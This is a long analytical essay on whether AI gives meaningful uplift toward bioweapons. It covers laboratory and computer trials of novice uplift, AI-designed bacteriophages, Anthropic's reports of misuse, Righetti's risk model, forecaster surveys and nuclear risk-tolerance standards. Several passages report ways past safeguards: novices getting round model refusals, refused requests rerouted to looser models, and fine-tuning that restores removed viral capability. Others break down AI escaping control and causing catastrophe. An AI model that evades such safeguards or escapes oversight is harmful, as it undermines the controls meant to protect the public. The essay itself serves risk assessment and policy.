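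In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, think the simplest forms of misuse would need only the basic skills.

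Both sides may be right about the skills they have in mind. They disagree about which skills a dangerous project would require, which is hard to settle in public because the details could help an attacker. Researchers can at least test how far novices get with and without AI.

### Written and computer-based tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on the portions they answered. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, which Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes as level with teams of top virologists.

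The experts' score of 22% is better than it looks. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a guesser would be right about 3% of the time. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the test shows that models have learned a good deal about troubleshooting that textbooks tend to leave out.

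It doesn't show whether a novice could use that knowledge. Early studies found little sign that novices could. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise also found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

Stronger models helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly 3.5 times as high.

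On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI, little better than guessing, and 27.7% with it, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. Models working alone often scored even higher, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. The models' safeguards seem to have done little to stop the novices, since about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

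AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. The result is weak evidence because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. The whole study also took place on a computer, so it couldn't show whether better answers lead to better laboratory work.

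### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomised controlled trial that tested this. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, so that only the AI should make a consistent difference between the groups.

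For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory four hours a day, five days a week. They had no guidance on the five tasks, which together modelled making a virus, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

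The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Other measures favoured the AI group. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The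 model gave an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI gave novices a very large advantage, such as a tenfold one, on tasks of this kind, but it can't rule out a doubling. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

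A trial of this size also cannot reliably detect rare successes. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from zero to one in 1,000. The chance of even one success among 77 people would be only 7%. Yet this kind of change, in which AI makes possible what was impossible before, matters most to the definition of dangerous AI.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process. But it was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for help and weren't allowed to study at home. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case.

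### Wrong advice and missing skill

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. This weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, which the low success rates had seemed at first to support. DNA assembly went much worse. Only 12 of the 77 people with AI completed it, although the original records suggested that 56 had requested the right materials.

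*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. It found that many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The AI models had often given wrong advice on this step, which people can do entirely on a computer.

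Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original records. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded in the lab at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more able. Bad advice still seems to have prevented many successes in the AI group, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes.

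Better advice alone may not be enough. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

The few earlier laboratory studies of this kind were small or short. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a harmless three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who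 got stuck, so the pilot is weak evidence of how much AI helps.

It was more useful for showing how AI can fail in a laboratory. In early trials of the set-up, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

### How forecasters did

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before anyone knew it. Most expected far more novices to succeed than did.

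| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists did worst. Although the virologists know how hard the work is, they seem to have underestimated how hard it is for beginners. But their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, near the later pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The survey included only 17 virologists, so this may be luck.

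After learning the result, the forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic. They also predicted that 7% of novices using AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had not seen the transcript analysis, which gives some reason to expect a bigger improvement.

### Models released since the trial

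Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the evidence on them comes mostly from written tests and from developers. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria. According to Hindustan Times, two RAND scientists showed that same month that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of one such procedure. We can't tell from either result whether a novice could carry out the instructions.

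Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless when experts use them. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. A month later Anthropic said its 2025 models had been far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. For current models, "the evidence is no longer certain", according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*.

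Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on written planning exercises with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. The gap is large, but this experiment also tested written work rather than laboratory work. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial like Active Site's with trained biologists. This is a serious omission because trained biologists are likely to reach a dangerous level of ability before novices do.

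Models also still appear to lack good experimental judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right experiment to do next.

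The criteria followed what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge, so a trained user who can give such hints would get more out of them than a novice.

### Biological design tools

Chatbots mostly help people find, understand and apply what biologists already know. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences. They predict how biological molecules will behave or propose new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, only a tiny fraction of which biologists had worked out in about six decades of experiments.

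Biological design tools mainly extend what experts can do. A journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience wrote in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that she looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little sense of the results. So a design tool could let a skilled group attempt work it otherwise couldn't while giving a novice almost nothing, and the novice trials don't measure the effect on skilled groups.

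By August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used Evo, a family of genome-design models, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory and killed their bacterial hosts. AI had previously designed parts of living systems, such as single proteins, but not a whole functioning genome.

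Designing a virus that harms people would be much harder than designing a bacteriophage. The researchers started from a small, well-studied bacteriophage, and Chan and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the working designs stay close to known sequences. A human pathogen would have to reproduce in people, spread between them and withstand their immune systems. Writing a genome that works in bacteria does not show that a model can produce any of those traits, and safely testing for them would be far harder than checking whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria. No published study reports a new human pathogen that AI designed and experiments confirmed.

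Evo 2's developers also left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. That lowers the risk, but other researchers recovered a modest amount of the missing ability by training the model further. Such changes are hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 biological AI tools that examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. The survey found that 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous in that group were fully open-source.

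AI agents can now run specialised software for their users and explain the output, so the distinction between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear. Chan and colleagues report that Claude designed new proteins on its own, and that laboratory experiments then confirmed the designs. In another project, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly, so users might eventually need less manual skill as well.

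*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that an AI agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the two separately. A developer that finds its chatbot safe by itself therefore still has to consider which tools people could connect to it.

### Reported misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Research into what makes a virus dangerous can also help scientists develop vaccines or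 spot a natural threat early.

The evidence on how much the AI contributed is mixed. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters had blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. In another case, a filter blocked help with a grant application linked to a military research institute. The platform that sent the request could pass refused questions to other AI models with looser restrictions, so one of them may still have helped.

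None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. The company said the cases were evidence of what its models could do, but not evidence that anyone would use the help to make a weapon. They do show that trained people, some with access to institutional laboratories, are using AI for this kind of research, which makes the shortage of trials with trained biologists harder to excuse.

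### What has been shown, and when

In 2021 Turchin thought narrow AI might become useful for making weapons by about 2026. The evidence for "AI that facilitates biotechnology misuse" varies widely across parts of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on written laboratory questions | Shown | Early 2025 |
| AI helps novices with computer-based biology | Shown, a large effect | Published February 2026 |
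| AI helps novices make progress in a laboratory | Probable, a modest effect | Trial in summer 2025 |
| AI helps novices complete a whole workflow | Not shown; a doubling remains possible | Trial in summer 2025 |
| AI helps trained biologists in dangerous laboratory work | Not measured in a public trial | None |
| AI designs a working virus | Shown for bacteriophages only | By August 2026 |
| Scientists use AI in research with weapons potential | Reported in five cases, intent unknown | December 2025 to August 2026 |
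| AI enables a biological catastrophe that people could not otherwise cause | Not shown | None |

Turchin's forecast was therefore about right if "useful" means giving relevant knowledge to people who lack it. The capability in the last row is the one that would make a model dangerous AI, and no public experiment could safely demonstrate it. Planners will have to judge it from indirect evidence, and under the five per cent rule they should act once they see a one-in-twenty chance that such a model exists. Anthropic has admitted that it can no longer say its current models are safe when skilled people use them, so it is hard to put the chance much lower than that.

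## From what AI can do to the chance of a catastrophe

An AI model that gives good advice about viruses can cause an epidemic only if someone who wants one uses that advice, succeeds in the laboratory, gets past the police and releases something that spreads. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a model's test score as only an input to a risk estimate. They find that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do.

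### From a laboratory test to deaths per year

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, extended the calculation to estimate deaths. He considered only one kind of attack, in which one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people in three years. Such people are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make an especially large difference to them. Attacks by larger groups and states would add to the total.

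His model multiplies six quantities:

- *A*, the number of people with enough money to try
- *L*, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- *O*, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- *R*, the share who would actually try in a given year
- *E*, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- *D*, the number of deaths if it does.

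He estimated the quantities from *A* to *R* separately for three groups.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a known virus today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able with strong AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share of those able who would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
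| Would try each year, per million, today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million, with AI help | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label the obstacles row as the share who would be caught, but his text and arithmetic treat it as the share who would succeed.)

The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. Degree statistics give a fair idea of *A*, but the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about *L*. Some thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage. Righetti also estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so AI would have to help novices succeed within three to six months to change the total much.

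*R* is even harder to estimate. Righetti compared it with past attempts to obtain biological weapons and with other rare violence, such as plots to kill American presidents. But public records omit many foiled plots, and heavy news coverage could inspire imitators. For *E*, he multiplied a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick it and an 80% chance that it would then spread. That gives 16%, which he rounded to 20%. For *D*, he used the history of natural epidemics to estimate about 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

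He then asked what would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. In the second, expert judges rate attack plans written with AI as satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own figures. The brackets show 90% ranges.

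| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' chance per year | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers' deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

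The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to try. At Righetti's central values, biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of attacks today. With AI help, science and engineering graduates would account for about 60%. Much of the increase also depends on his assumption that people without PhDs would be twice as willing to try if AI improved their chances. Without that assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7%. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, he puts the yearly chance at 1.3% and the deaths at 52,000.

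The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they had read a draft of his reasoning before answering. The six specialists by themselves expected a much smaller effect, a rise in deaths from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

The Active Site trial is some evidence on whether AI had passed the laboratory test by mid-2025. Novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices without it. At the top of the trial's 95% interval, roughly 17% of novices would succeed with AI, against 6.6% without it. A 10-point gain was therefore unlikely, though the trial doesn't quite rule it out. Its participants and tasks also differed from those in Righetti's scenario.

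### Why the medians do not multiply

Multiplying Righetti's 0.15% by his 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice his figure of 2,000. The mismatch comes from mixing means with medians. Righetti gave each input a range instead of a single value, ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew 100,000 random combinations from those ranges, and reported the medians of the results.

Suppose a quantity is 1 in two cases out of three and 10 in the third. Its median is 1 and its mean is 4. If we multiply two independent quantities of this kind, the mean of the product is 4 × 4 = 16, but the median is 10, even though the product of the medians is 1. The median of a sum can also differ from the sum of the medians, which matters here because the model adds the results for three groups.

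Righetti's 2.5 million is also close to a mean. He mostly used lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of one million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

"Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean, which a planner needs to compare the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save. Lognormal curves with the same 90% ranges as Righetti's results have means of about 9,000 deaths a year without AI help and nearly 80,000 with it. The reviewers' median with AI help is lower than Righetti's, but their range is wider, so the mean for their curve is still about 66,000. These means depend heavily on the worst few per cent of outcomes, which nobody knows much about, but the reviewers' lower median gives little reason to be less worried than Righetti.

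### What forecasters expect from AI and biology

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covered laboratory accidents and attacks, whether by states or individuals. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

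OpenAI's o3 model had met that condition by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

The experts also thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25%. They lowered that to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and made the models hard to trick, and if governments required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

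Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people who forecast the Active Site result a similar question. Their median estimate was also 0.3%, although a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. When 65 of them answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for the case where a repeat of the trial found a fivefold advantage from AI. The median for that case was 0.7%, so they expected most of the extra laboratory skill not to lead to a catastrophe.

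The earlier survey put the risk at 1.5% if a model passed the virology test, but the later survey, taken after o3 had passed it, put the risk at 0.2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because different people answered the surveys and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people. A likely explanation for the lower figure is that the experts who said 1.5% expected a model that passed the test to be much more capable in other ways too. When a model passed it years early, the result was weaker evidence of those other capabilities than they had assumed. A conditional forecast can therefore be out of date as soon as its condition is met.

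### Breaking down a catastrophe caused by AI itself

The same method works for AI that acts independently, though with far less data. To cause a catastrophe, such AI has to be built, have goals its developers did not intend, escape their control and then do enormous harm. The overall chance is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's argument has this form. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe above 10%, while reviewers who used his steps reached different numbers.

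The break-ins of 2026 are limited evidence about escape, and nobody has any data on the last step.

Uncertainty about the steps can make the mean of their product much higher than the median. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that each of the four steps has a 10% or a 90% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and the mean of the product is 6.25%. But in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations, the product is below 1%, and the median is only 0.81%. The combination in which all four steps have a 90% chance gives a product of 66% and accounts for about two-thirds of the mean.

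In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates relies mainly on this effect to argue for a low estimate. He calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, argued that means are misleading when the uncertainty is this large, and thought it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Someone who doesn't know which of the 16 combinations is the real one still faces a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, not 0.81%, and should plan for that, even though Bates is right that most of the possibilities may be fairly safe. The low median is more useful as a sign that research could change the estimate a lot, even by settling just one step.

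Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued over the related question of how to average probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary mean is about 26%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the high answer, is about 9%. One reader thought the essay was far too confident in its choice of average. There is no agreed way to average different people's opinions, so anyone who publishes an average should say how they calculated it.

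The example also assumes the steps are independent. If one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, made all four steps likely or all four unlikely, the mean would be 33% instead of 6.25%. Righetti dealt with the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who has already succeeded at difficult laboratory work is probably more capable than average, so he raised his estimate of their chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles.

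### Fault trees and event trees

A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power use event trees and fault trees to avoid this. An event tree starts with one event, such as the release of a model, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

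If a disaster requires several independent failures to all happen, its probability is the product of their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the probability is 1 minus the product of the chances that each failure doesn't happen. For example, if AI could cause a catastrophe by either of two independent routes, with chances of 5% and 3%, the total chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%. An estimate that included only the first route would give 5%.

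Touzet and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the disaster, because these show where another safeguard would help most. They also discuss a bow-tie diagram, which puts a fault tree to the left of a central event and an event tree to the right. If the central event is a loss of control over an AI agent, the left side might include tests to catch odd behaviour, and the right side a plan for shutting the agent down.

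Trees also make it easier to spot safeguards that would fail together. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. If the same tricks defeat both, both fail at once 10% of the time. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. But a tree can't supply the missing probabilities or include a route that nobody has thought of.

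### Surveys of the overall risk

Most published figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe come from asking people rather than from a worked-out chain or tree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

| Group | Asked | Event by 2100 | Median |
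|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
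| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

Individual estimates vary much more than the medians do. According to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders*, the tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after leaving out seven people who said zero.

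In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried experts together for a longer discussion, but this barely narrowed the gap between them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a gap of roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe, which narrowed by only about one point. The two sides were much closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%.

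The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, so their records don't resolve the disagreement either. Who took part may explain some of the gap. Among the experts, 42% had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

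Selection bias is an even bigger problem with the AI safety leaders. Their mean estimate was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic estimated that the people invited to their summit represent perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The question also combined extinction with a permanent loss of power, and one respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.

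*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the expert panel's forecasts separately for each speed of AI progress. The median expert saw a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

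In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. *Prioritizing risks from AI* puts the number of experts at 272. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%. But "catastrophic" here includes $100 billion in losses, or a severe loss of privacy or democratic norms, as well as a million deaths, so none of these figures is the chance of a global catastrophe in the sense that matters for dangerous AI.

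### Whether such numbers should guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should ignore these estimates. It says a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones, but no such theory covers AI and the people who govern it.

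Narayanan and Kapoor show that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never says less than 1%. Telling with confidence which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who calls a one-in-a-million risk 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

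They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting, which would push estimates up. The wording of a question can also change estimates greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds.

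Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with legitimacy. They argue that a government must give people a reason they could accept when it restricts what they may build, and that a guess about the risk doesn't qualify. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects.

One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also about probability and has no more data behind it. And if policies should do good when the risk is negligible, they should also do good when it is high. This seems right, because a government that declines to use a number still has to decide how much to spend and what to forbid. Those decisions imply some view of how large the risk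 is, and writing the number down at least lets other people challenge it.

The criticism also applies more strongly to a bare figure for extinction by 2100 than to Righetti's model, where critics can separately check the number of graduates, the record of past attacks and the deaths in natural epidemics. Even in that model, the ratio between the yearly risks with and without AI help is more trustworthy than the risks themselves. If Righetti's estimate of the chance that an attack spreads is wrong by a factor of ten, both yearly risks are wrong by the same factor, but AI help still multiplies the risk by seven.

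How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A commenter on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests choosing the level of risk that would change a policy before arguing about the probability. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction this century at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. A government that would act at 0.1% would act on either estimate, but one that would act only at 1% needs to know which is closer to the truth.

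## What acceptable risk means and how other fields set it

A government that acts on risk estimates has to decide how much risk is too much. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have made that decision for decades, and many publish their limits as numbers. Turchin's 5% looks very high beside those limits when both are expressed as a person's chance of dying in a given year.

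### Tolerable, acceptable and unacceptable risk

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to fall further where possible. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it as it is. The 1992 document revised guidance that HSE first published in 1988. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, had recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidance on how much nuclear risk people should tolerate.

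The guidance divides risks into three bands:

- An unacceptable risk is so high that no ordinary benefit justifies it.
- A tolerable risk is one that people may run only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).
- A broadly acceptable risk is so low that the regulator need not ask for further improvements.

A risk can be broadly acceptable without being negligible. HSE treats the yearly chance of being killed by lightning, about 1 in 10 million, as negligible. Its broadly acceptable band goes up to ten times that, 1 in a million, which is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home.

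Under ALARP, an operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. British courts have never said how much more counts as gross. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has no formula either, but its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) takes a factor of 10 as the starting point for high risks. A new valve that cuts the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would prevent 0.36 deaths on average over 40 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £720,000, and with a factor of 10 the operator should fit it unless it costs more than about £7.2 million.

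The bands are less rigid than they sound. The legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three, even the lowest, while most of the numerical boundaries are policy rather than law. ONR may also let a plant run above the upper limit if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk quickly. Some facilities, such as stores of hazardous nuclear material, can't be made safe by shutting them down.

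### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, and regulators usually calculate it for whoever is most exposed. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that harm many people at once. A chemical plant in a desert might pose the same risk to its nearest neighbour as one beside a city, but only an accident at the plant beside the city could kill thousands. HSE also notes that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible.

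Engineers show societal risk on an F-N diagram. For each number of deaths *N*, they add up the yearly frequencies of all the accidents that would kill *N* or more people, and plot the total, *F*. Both scales are logarithmic because the numbers cover such a wide range. The regulator then draws limit lines across the diagram. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), which Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US rail regulator, recommends two:

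unacceptable above *F* = 10⁻³/*N*; acceptable below *F* = 10⁻⁵/*N*.

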